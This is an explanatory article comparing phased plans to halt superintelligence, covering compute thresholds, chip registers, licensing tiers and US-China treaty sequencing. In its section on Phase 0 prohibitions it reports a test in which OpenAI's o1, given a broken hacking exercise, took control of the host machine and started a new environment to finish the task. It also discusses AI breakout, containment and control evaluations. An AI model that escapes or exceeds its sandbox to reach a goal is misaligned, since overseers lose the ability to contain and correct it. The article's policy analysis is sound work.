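# Phased international plans to halt superintelligence and permit tool AI

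## What the plans propose and the terms they use

Phased plans to halt superintelligence are proposals for governments to stop anyone from building AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive work, while still allowing AI that people can control. Researchers and campaign groups have been writing them since 2023. Most begin with domestic measures, move to a treaty with its own institutions, and end in a lasting regime under which controllable AI stays legal. The halt is a legally binding stop to development towards superintelligence, and its length varies by plan. Neither the United States nor China, which lead in AI, has adopted one of these plans. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported in autumn 2026 that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

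### Kinds of AI

Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks. A chess program can beat every human player, but its developers must retrain it before it can do anything else. General AI, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, uses a single model for writing, programming, translation and many other tasks.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with little supervision between them. A coding agent, for example, reads a program, changes it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Agents can also act in ways their handlers did not intend. According to Nautilus, this happened in a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was one of that year's incidents that alarmed people inside the industry.

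*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable humans. Aguirre is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A system can be strong in one or two of these properties without being AGI. Tool AI does useful work under human control and lacks the full combination. A program that reads medical scans better than any radiologist but leaves the treatment to a doctor is tool AI. A broad assistant can also be tool AI, as long as it needs a person to oversee it. The boundary is a matter of degree, because a company can make the same assistant more autonomous by letting it act for longer between checks.

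Superintelligence is AI more capable than AGI, but definitions vary. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines it as AI that exceeds human-level performance "in most or all domains". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A system slightly better than people at most things would meet the first definition but not the second. Neither definition gives an inspector anything to measure before the system exists, which is partly why several of the plans regulate computing power.

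### Compute, chips and weights

In training, developers adjust a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well. Inference is the running of the finished model, as when ChatGPT answers a question. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it. Both are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By 2025 there were about 30 such models, according to the *Summary* of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades.

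AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from one Dutch supplier, ASML. Since chips differ in speed, the plans count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Current training runs need very many chips. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra.

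A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a licence, monitoring or a ban applies. MIRI's draft requires states to monitor training above 10²² FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁴, a tenth of the level that GPT-4 passed. States must also bring any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Sixteen H100s, the most allowed outside a monitored facility, would therefore need about a week at full speed to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Miotti's 2023 draft also sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ but counts 32-bit operations, of which an H100 performs far fewer per second, so the same threshold can permit different amounts of training.

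Any fixed compute threshold also becomes more permissive each year because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute. Miotti proposes a yearly conference to revise the thresholds. MIRI adds restrictions on the research itself, a much more intrusive demand on states.

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Nobody can recall weights after publication, and *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that stolen weights can't be recalled either. A halt on new models would therefore not remove those already in circulation.

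### The shared premise and those who reject it

The plans share the premise that nobody should yet build an AI far more capable than people, because nobody can yet control one. Aguirre attributes this lack of control to how developers make AI. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but the developers of a neural network only adjust its weights until it scores well, and they cannot tell from the finished weights what it will do in a new situation. This ignorance is tolerable with a weak system, because people can watch and correct it. A superintelligence might work hundreds of times faster than its overseers and keep track of far more information, leaving them without the time or understanding to correct it. Aguirre calls such a system "inherently uncontrollable". Persuasion's June 2026 essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* contrasts nuclear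 weapons, which remain tools in human hands, with a superintelligence, which would be an agent with its own objectives.

The plans leave open the possibility that superintelligence could be built safely later. MIRI predicts catastrophe from superhuman AI built "using present methods", and Miotti's draft leaves room for superintelligence once the international community is confident that people can control it. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported that scientists, policymakers and actors had publicly called for a pause until superintelligence is proven safe and controllable.

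The plans share a premise but differ on how likely disaster is and what would remove the danger. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 10 to 30 per cent, according to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要*. Both views are judgements without experimental support, but they matter because someone who expects extinction will accept greater sacrifices to avoid it than someone who thinks it a one-in-ten risk. Aguirre argues that many of the dangers would remain even if researchers solved alignment, the work of making an AI reliably do what people want. A few companies could still absorb most of the economy, and a state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. A breakthrough in alignment would therefore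 remove much of MIRI's case for a halt but leave a good part of Aguirre's.

Others reject the premise or the urgency. On 13 September 2026, President Donald Trump dismissed talk of guardrails as worry about things that would never happen, and said "Whoever wins AI wins". His vice-president, JD Vance, called AI companies' requests to be regulated a Trojan horse. Both remarks appear in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Trump that cites the Associated Press. Neither man addressed whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and the worry about losing to China is a stronger argument against a pause by one country than against a treaty that binds both. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed that month's calls to slow down, and Parekh (2026) sided with him in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, a newsletter for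 investors. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* set out a technical objection in 2025, saying that progress had stalled and that many researchers doubted that systems trained to predict the next word would ever become AGI. Models released since then have made the claim of a stall out of date. The doubt about the method is harder to settle, and if it is justified, a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid useful models without preventing anything.

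Some critics who accept the danger doubt the proposed remedy. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of frontier AI, reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and called in September for the industry to slow down, considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the complaint that a slowdown would entrench the largest laboratories just as smaller firms were trying to catch up.

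The remaining dispute is about timing. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote late in 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave Congress "maybe a year" to act. In an AP-NORC poll of early October 2026, quoted in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), 64 per cent of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent that the pace was about right and 8 per cent that it was too slow. People who think AI is developing too fast may still oppose a ban.

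### Who wrote the plans, and why

The two forerunners date from 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) to oversee a moratorium on all AI development above a set amount of compute. Andrea Miotti, then at the London AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty because few people had yet put such ideas into legal text. Their draft borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It sets a compute ceiling and a lower threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they follow safety rules.

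Miotti went on to lead the campaign group ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. *A Narrow Path* takes the risk of extinction as given, asks what response would deal with it for at least 20 years, and reports finding no other comprehensive plan. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

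Aguirre's essay followed in March 2025. He argued that people could have most of what they hope for from AI, in medicine or science for instance, without AGI, and he proposed caps on compute and strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems. In the same month, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Under it, developers could initially keep training above a compute threshold, subject to audits, but a network of national safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

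*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, November 2025) proposes to stop dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. It sets out a bargain between the United States and China that other states would join later, and it cites arms control precedents for each article.

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." He wants the growth that AI could bring and thinks people will get it only if they avoid the risks.

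The newest plan is an October 2026 working paper by more than two dozen researchers, who call their idea a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models and cannot practically train new ones. Krueger (2026), one of the co-authors, argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that such chips would not help advance AI even if someone stole or smuggled them. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, his colleagues Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and Wesley Holliday estimate that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient.

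| Plan | Authors | Date | Form | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Hausenloy and colleagues | 2023 | Policy paper | Put a moratorium on advanced AI under one international organisation |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence | Miotti and Wasil | 2023 | Draft treaty | Ban AI above a global compute cap |
| *A Narrow Path* | ControlAI | October 2024 | Policy paper | Prevent superintelligence for 20 years and build a stable system of oversight |
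| *Keep the Future Human* | Aguirre | March 2025 | Essay | Keep AGI and superintelligence unbuilt and develop tool AI instead |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Scholefield, Martin and Barten | March 2025 | Policy paper | Audit large training runs and pause them if the risk is unacceptable |
| International agreement on superintelligence | MIRI | November 2025 | Draft treaty | Halt progress towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely |
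| *AI 2040: Plan A* | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | Scenario | Delay superintelligence to 2040 and use the time for alignment |
| "Hardwired" pause | Krueger and colleagues | October 2026 | Working paper | Stop frontier training for about ten years by changing which chips exist |

The table includes Plan A for comparison, because it is not a plan for tool AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how long such deals can last, reports that under Plan A Washington and Beijing strike a deal in 2029, freeze the most advanced AI in 2035, once it matches the best human experts, and let development resume in 2040. By 2035, according to ITmedia, AI does about 85 per cent of all work. An AI that matches the best people in every field and works largely by itself combines the autonomy, generality and intelligence that Aguirre's essay would keep apart. Plan A therefore permits for years a kind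 of AI that he does not want built unless humanity as a whole deliberately decides to build it. The scenario's authors also describe a stricter alternative, Plan S. One of them, answering a reader who wanted a complete ban on new models, wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A".

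## The order of the phases and what each depends on

Five of the plans give their steps in enough detail to compare. They disagree mainly about whether to start with bans in individual countries, confidence-building between the United States and China, a deal between those two governments, or a treaty that leads to a pause only if the risk becomes unacceptable. The choice determines which governments bear the burden early and how much protection remains if a later step fails.

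### Five sequences

ControlAI divides *A Narrow Path* into three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately set up laws and regulators and commit to the same prohibitions by treaty. The laws would enforce four conditions, which ControlAI also put to US lawmakers: no AI may surpass people at general tasks, improve other AIs, break out of its environment or lack a convincing safety case. ControlAI says these measures, if carried out correctly, should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, would add international institutions so that the prohibitions survive rivalry between states and rogue developers' attempts to evade them. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would use the protected time to learn how to measure intelligence and build powerful AI that stays under human control.

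Phase 2 assumes that nobody is building superintelligence elsewhere. Phase 0 can last 20 years only if every country able to build superintelligence joins and stays in, which is largely what Phase 1 has to secure, so Phases 0 and 1 have to overlap. starship006 (2024), a pseudonymous blogger, objected that the safety conditions are costly and the measures needed to meet them would be unpopular. If a government dropped a condition for that reason, the later phases would have less to stabilise.

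Aguirre's plan starts with one country and then extends to others. An example in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human sets limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. First, the US executive branch, citing national security, asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the training limit. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. Read literally, the last condition excludes the many Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The US government also opens talks with other countries that host AI development and warns them that it may lift its own pause if they refuse to follow.

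The second step turns the request into regulation. Within about a year, developers must register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chip makers must meet new hardware requirements. A cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, roughly a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. In the third step, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In the fourth step, the chips report their use directly to that agency, and each country makes the limits agreed between the agency and the signatories law. The American hardware rules are the minimum standard for the other countries, so if the United States never finishes the second step, its negotiators have no working system to offer in the third.

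Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". In the first, the US and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both governments start tracking chips and researching verification. In the second, they exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of very large training runs. The reports cover purpose, hardware and the location of data centres but leave out weights and algorithms. In the third, they negotiate the ban on large training runs and test ways of checking how chips are used. The halt begins only in the fourth stage, when the agreement takes effect. The fifth stage is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth is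 for building it safely.

MIRI's researchers would prefer an earlier halt. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of them, advises against merely keeping open the option to stop later, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. The stages are for governments not yet willing to sign the full agreement.

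The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would take effect before any halt. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose audits of the model, information security and company governance. Training above the compute threshold would continue unless the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, found the risk unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* counts loss of control among those risks. A halt therefore depends on the institutes recognising the danger in time.

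Plan A also starts with an agreement, but its pause comes about six years later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, describes the steps in between. After several alarming AI releases, a US president proposes joint regulation to China. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them all into data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, they let companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. Once the pause begins, the governments use the best of these models to work on alignment. If they become certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over such things as nuclear weapons before anyone builds superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project's researchers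 think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, which helps to explain why the plan uses the time before the pause to build better AI.

| Plan | Starting point | What the first step takes as given | What must be true before the plan moves on | When the halt begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | National bans | Governments accept the danger and will legislate | Enough countries have bans to support joint institutions; those institutions are stable before Phase 2 | Phase 0, at once |
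| *Keep the Future Human* | US pause | Companies comply with a request | US chip controls work; other chip-making countries will sign | Step 1 in the United States, step 4 among signatories |
| MIRI's staged version | Confidence-building | Washington and Beijing will share information | Both trust the tests of chip-use checks | Stage 4 |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Risk trigger | States will sign before anyone has proved the danger | Safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable | Only if the institutes order it |
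| *AI 2040: Plan A* | US-China deal | Both governments prefer a tie to a race | Nearly all chips are in audited data centres before the ceiling rises | Mid-2030s |

### Confidence-building, a deal or a trigger

Confidence-building requires the least from states at the start and has historical precedent. The nuclear agreements came one at a time: the IAEA's statute in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, and the START treaty on long-range weapons in 1991 after nine years of negotiation. Article III of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign work to the IAEA, which was already more than a decade old. No such agency exists for AI, so an AI treaty has to create one.

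The drawback is that progress is slow. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. The two sides have produced research reports, including three on terminology. Shared terms will help whoever drafts a treaty, but the talks have not required either government to give anything up, and the early stages of MIRI's scenario would not either.

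A bilateral deal addresses the hardest problem first, because neither side will stop alone. The contributor to Plan A argues that China would agree because it shares American worries about disruption and is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that this is why Washington would refuse. Plan A attracts Beijing with access to algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up, but a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The scenario assumes that the United States makes wise decisions while every other country pursues its own interests. Friedman's objection challenges that assumption about the United States, so the scenario's analysis of Chinese motives does not answer it.

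Advocates of a deal also disagree about how much two countries can achieve alone. Scher and colleagues expect a US-China agreement without global enforcement to hold only until the next closest country catches up, probably in a couple of years. The contributor to Plan A considers bringing in other countries a courtesy, since none of them can do much with AI. The difference is smaller than it looks, because in Plan A Washington and Beijing control the chip supply and send chips only to licensed customers, which is a form of global enforcement. If a third country began to make advanced chips, Plan A would face the same difficulty that Scher and colleagues expect.

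The Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires the least of developers unless something goes wrong, but the test for danger is weak. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording prompts can significantly alter a model's results, and that the UK's AI safety institute says evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. For instance, a model that answers biology questions well may not help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI could make a bioweapon, and working back to a practical test. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that a model is safe, so development would pause if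 its safety were in doubt.

Scher and colleagues warn that a pause triggered by a finding of danger may come after someone has already trained a model that could do catastrophic harm, a problem that better tests would not solve. Governments would then have to control who runs that model as well as who trains the next one, and controls on running models are more invasive. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a milder response for automated AI research. If that research crosses a risk threshold set in advance, governments would encourage companies to shift computing power and staff towards applications or towards making further automation safer. This would cost companies less than a halt, so a government might act on weaker evidence, but research would continue.

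### Whether one country should go first

One argument for starting with national measures is speed. A legislature can pass a law without waiting for another government, and Aguirre's opening request would not need a law. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* also argues that each country that commits makes a global restriction more likely, and that countries that have acted at home can build pressure for a treaty. ControlAI tested its approach on British lawmakers and won public support from more than 20 in under three months, over a third of those it briefed. That is a good rate for a small campaign, but Parliament has well over a thousand members, and a public statement of support does not commit a lawmaker to vote for a bill.

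Credibility is another argument for putting domestic controls first. A government that has registered its large clusters and licensed its developers can show a negotiating partner that it can stop them. Without those powers, a president could sign an agreement and then find that no agency had the authority or information to carry it out.

The main argument against stopping alone is that the US could lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a US pause. Aguirre allows about a year for his second step, so on that estimate American companies could lose their lead before the US licensing rules were complete. The loss would be smaller if the pause covered only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, since companies could go on improving models below that limit. Aguirre's other protection is the warning that Washington may resume.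 This limits the possible loss, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their chips and researchers ready for a restart, and a rival may doubt that the pause is serious.

A national ban also gives the country that adopts it no assurance about what other countries will do. Scholefield and colleagues list three reasons why researchers prefer international agreements: checking compliance takes cooperation because the hardware supply chain is global, harm from AI crosses borders, and competition pushes states to neglect safety. MIRI answers part of this objection by arguing that an agreement can work without every country, provided its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This argument supports a coalition more than a single country, since even the United States would need the cooperation of Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and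 ASML are based.

The dispute narrows once preparing to halt is treated separately from halting. MIRI's treaty would require each member to create or empower a domestic agency and pass laws with penalties, so countries need national powers whichever order they choose. Scher and colleagues also list steps governments could begin now, such as tracking chips, opening hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and arranging for AI companies to share non-public information with officials. None of these steps would make a country lose its position in AI. A country that builds the powers alone, but uses them to halt development only when its main rival does the same, gets most of the speed and credibility of halting alone with a small part of the competitive loss. However, it does not set an example by stopping first, and it leaves the world unprotected if the rival never agrees.

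### How a late first phase undoes the later ones

In MIRI's plan, the ban on large training runs depends on a register of AI chips, because inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing until they know where it is. A delay in the register would therefore delay those checks. The United States and China start tracking their chips in the first stage, and by the time the agreement takes effect, each should already be monitoring its clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors can then begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 take up to two years, and smaller ones are never registered.

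The cut-off of 16 H100-equivalents assumes that smaller clusters are too weak to matter, which is true only while training methods stay roughly as they are. Scher and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year, so the cut-off must fall by the same factor each year to give the same assurance. If research continues and the first stage starts a year late, the cut-off has to fall to about five. With a two-year delay it falls to just under two, and with a three-year delay to less than one. Inspectors would then have to find single chips, which MIRI's own timetable leaves out.

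Neither Washington nor Beijing could then tell whether the other was keeping the training ban, and each would have reason to suspect a covert project. The fifth stage, in which researchers work on alignment without a race, would lose the protection that makes it possible. Further delay would put banned training within reach of ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could or should monitor.

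The factor of three is an average, and the actual figure could be higher or lower. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of progress on its own. Slower progress would give negotiators more time. Governments could also gain time by restricting research on algorithms before they finish counting chips, since that research reduces the size of the cluster needed to train a given model. In MIRI's scenario, though, the research restrictions take effect with the rest of the agreement in stage four, and they are probably the hardest part to agree on early.

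A delay would affect Plan A at a different point. Its monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop, and by the mid-2030s the audited data centres must contain AIs as capable as the best human minds. The safety case depends on keeping those AIs inside. The data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out over the network would take decades, and other AIs would watch everything the models did. If the monitoring or the security were late, the two governments would have to delay raising the ceiling and prolong the deal, and the contributor to Plan A regards the deal's collapse as the biggest risk of going too slowly. If they raised the ceiling on schedule, they would allow models to be trained before the data centres could contain them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes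 an economy that by then roughly doubles every year and in which only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work, so the pressure to raise the ceiling would be strong.

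## National measures before any treaty

Two plans open with national measures. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* starts with abilities that no AI should have and uses licences to keep developers away from them. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* starts with a cap on computing power, which officials can measure, and adds rules about abilities as the law develops. In *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre writes that he would also endorse ControlAI's plan, but that it would take even more political will than his own.

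### The prohibitions in Phase 0

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American lawmakers, contains the shortest statement of the Phase 0 prohibitions. They apply to every model, including those too small to need a licence.

The ban on AIs breaking out of their environment also covers permitted use of outside systems or networks if the regulator considers the access unsafe. A company that gave an agent free use of the internet could therefore break the rule before the agent did anything unexpected. In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti argued that every other safeguard depends on containment and becomes useless if an AI can leave. His example was a test in which testers gave OpenAI's o1 model a hacking exercise that didn't work. The model gained control of the machine hosting the exercise,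 started a new environment and solved the problem there. It got past one layer of containment but never left the server, and Miotti acknowledged that people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out. He wants outside inspectors to decide such cases. The company would have to prove that its model can't break out, remove that ability, or give up the model.

Under the ban on "unbounded" AI, Miotti wants developers to be able to say in advance what a system can and cannot do, as engineers calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before they build it. This is easy for a program that has learned only from cancer scans and produces only text, and fairly easy for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The developer of a general model might show that its training data contained no chemistry. Miotti thinks general systems can be bounded in principle but says that nobody has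 done it, and that developers may still be discovering new abilities a year after release. Read strictly, the rule would take every general-purpose assistant now in use off the market.

ControlAI asks for less in the version of its brief for other countries. That version requires a safety case, described as a robust argument that the AI won't use the abilities of concern. A chatbot with knowledge of chemistry that reliably refuses to help with weapons could pass that test and fail the stricter one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines the term more fully, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer usually writes it, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. The nuclear and aviation industries already work this way. The American brief misstates the rule. As printed, it bars a system unless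 nobody can make a safety case for it, which is the opposite of what ControlAI intends.

### The dispute over "found systems"

Miotti argues for banning AI that improves other AI because people could not keep up with improvement at machine speed, and any limit they had set would soon be of little use. To keep the ban narrow, ControlAI coined the term "found systems" for AI that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation (training) rather than by writing code. The ban applies when one found system improves another. People may still improve AI themselves, and hand-written programs may still optimise other hand-written programs.

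In Miotti's examples, the rule would prohibit GPT-4 from contributing considerably to the development of GPT-5 but would allow an AI to transcribe a meeting of GPT-5's developers. It would also allow Nvidia to use AI to design chips. Better chips speed up AI development too, so this exemption leaves one route to faster progress open.

starship006 objected to a different part of the wording, the ban on AI playing "a major role" in improving AI. The plan allows an assistant to write trivial functions or correct typing errors. Many programmers, however, have an assistant write a whole function and then edit it, which is much faster than writing it themselves, and it is unclear how much time an assistant must save before its role becomes major. starship006 expects the line to be either too strict to enforce or too loose to matter, and expects laboratories to fight it because it interferes with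 their main work. The alternative on offer is a simpler plan built around control evaluations, which test whether people could keep a model in check even if it tried to get round them.

A similar complaint appeared under the forum post announcing *A Narrow Path*. The reply was that the "found systems" definition limits the policy to "a very small subset of all AI activities". A reader answered that the policy was still fairly onerous, because nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, consists of weights found by optimisation.

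Both are partly right. Almost every AI product now in use is a found system, but the ban applies only when such a product works on another one. A hospital or law firm could keep its assistant, but an engineer at OpenAI would lose it for much of the working day. The ban would also apply to anyone who uses a chatbot to help train a small model of their own. The definition greatly reduces the number of people affected, but the rule is just as strict for AI developers. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic already used their own models to speed up their engineers. The practice has since become routine, so the ban would disrupt their work more today.

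The briefs are also less precise than the definition. They would bar AI systems from improving other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans", and "particularly" implies that the ban also covers hand-written systems. A law copied from the briefs would be broader than the one Miotti defends.

### Three licences and a regulator

Most of the regulator's everyday work would be licensing. ControlAI proposes a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP and a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which is about 100 H100s. At full speed, a site of that size would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the compute licence would apply well before a site could host a large run by itself. Providers would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are, much as banks do.

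Developers who build products on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare the product's purpose and sector. ControlAI wants to prevent a company from getting approval for one harmless use of a model that can do far more. Approval would be automatic for products that add no significant abilities. The rule would still apply to thousands of small firms, and its effect on them would depend heavily on how quickly automatic approvals are issued.

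The compute provider or the developer would also have to shut a model down in an emergency if the authorities asked. A commenter on the forum post worried that companies would hesitate because a shutdown would be expensive, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if officials used it needlessly. This would make a shutdown faster but give attackers a single switch to target.

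In the United States, ControlAI wants Congress to turn the Department of Commerce's AI Safety Institute, which the government has since renamed, into an independent agency. The president would nominate its commissioners, the Senate would confirm them for staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. An AI Security Board would set thresholds and could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The agency could charge fees to the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drug makers, though it might depend on a few very big companies rather than a large number of them.

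Under the version for other countries, the regulator could go beyond fines to withdraw licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal charges against developers. Phase 0 would also let it close whole projects, have teams dismissed and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Governments would hesitate to dissolve a company whose models banks and hospitals rely on, so regulators would probably use the lesser penalties most often. Phase 0 also depends on regulators being able to act independently of politicians, which is doubtful in China and not guaranteed elsewhere.

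The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* gives the opposite advice on institutions. It recommends that Britain's AI institute become an independent technical body and stay out of regulation. Companies might well show less to testers who could later prosecute them. But a separate regulator would need its own experts, and few people have the skills.

### Aguirre's request and the year after it

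Aguirre's opening request to stop training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP needs no new law, but it carries no penalties. *Who Can Say No?* describes the same weakness in supervision by contract, where a laboratory facing a stop that would waste years of work can withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. A request binds companies even less than a contract does. Aguirre's request could still succeed for some months if only a few companies could train at that scale and each saw the others comply.

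The second step is titled "US oversight and licensing", but the one-year deadline in the Keep the Future Human appendixes covers only registration, hardware requirements and reports of how much computing the owners' chips have done. Full licences would take longer because an agency would have to judge applications. Registration has a precedent because President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until his successor rescinded it. Aguirre would start the computing reports as quarterly good-faith estimates and later require cryptographic proof of the computing behind each output.

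He would also have companies count all the training compute that affected the finished model, including the training of any other model whose output went into its data. Suppose a laboratory spends 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on one model, uses it to write training material for another, and spends 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on that one. Each run is below the cap, but the new model counts as 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and exceeds it. The rule would stop a company from training a small model on the answers of a large one and reporting only the small run. It leaves other loopholes, because trial models that people examine and throw away don't count, and the count goes back no further than the point where a person has made "a significant change to the input". Whether editing machine-written text is a significant change would be open to dispute.

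Aguirre would rely on liability while regulators get organised. Anyone who built a highly autonomous, general and capable system would be liable for the harm it caused, even if they had not been careless, and each company involved could have to pay all the damages. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers could avoid these rules by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, by proving that it is safe, or by using no more than a tenth of the compute the caps allow. Aguirre argues that legislatures could do this at once, whereas the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. However, a liability bill could also stall. Liability is also a poor deterrent against the disaster that worries him most, because nobody could sue after it. Aguirre accepts that liability cannot replace regulation and wants judges to have the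 power to halt dangerous work before it causes harm.

His licences come in five tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | Nothing | A safety case if the risk and use justify it |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | A safety case and independent audits, with official approval |
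| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, a kill switch that nobody can remove, and other safeguards |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP for training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running | Prohibited | Prohibited |

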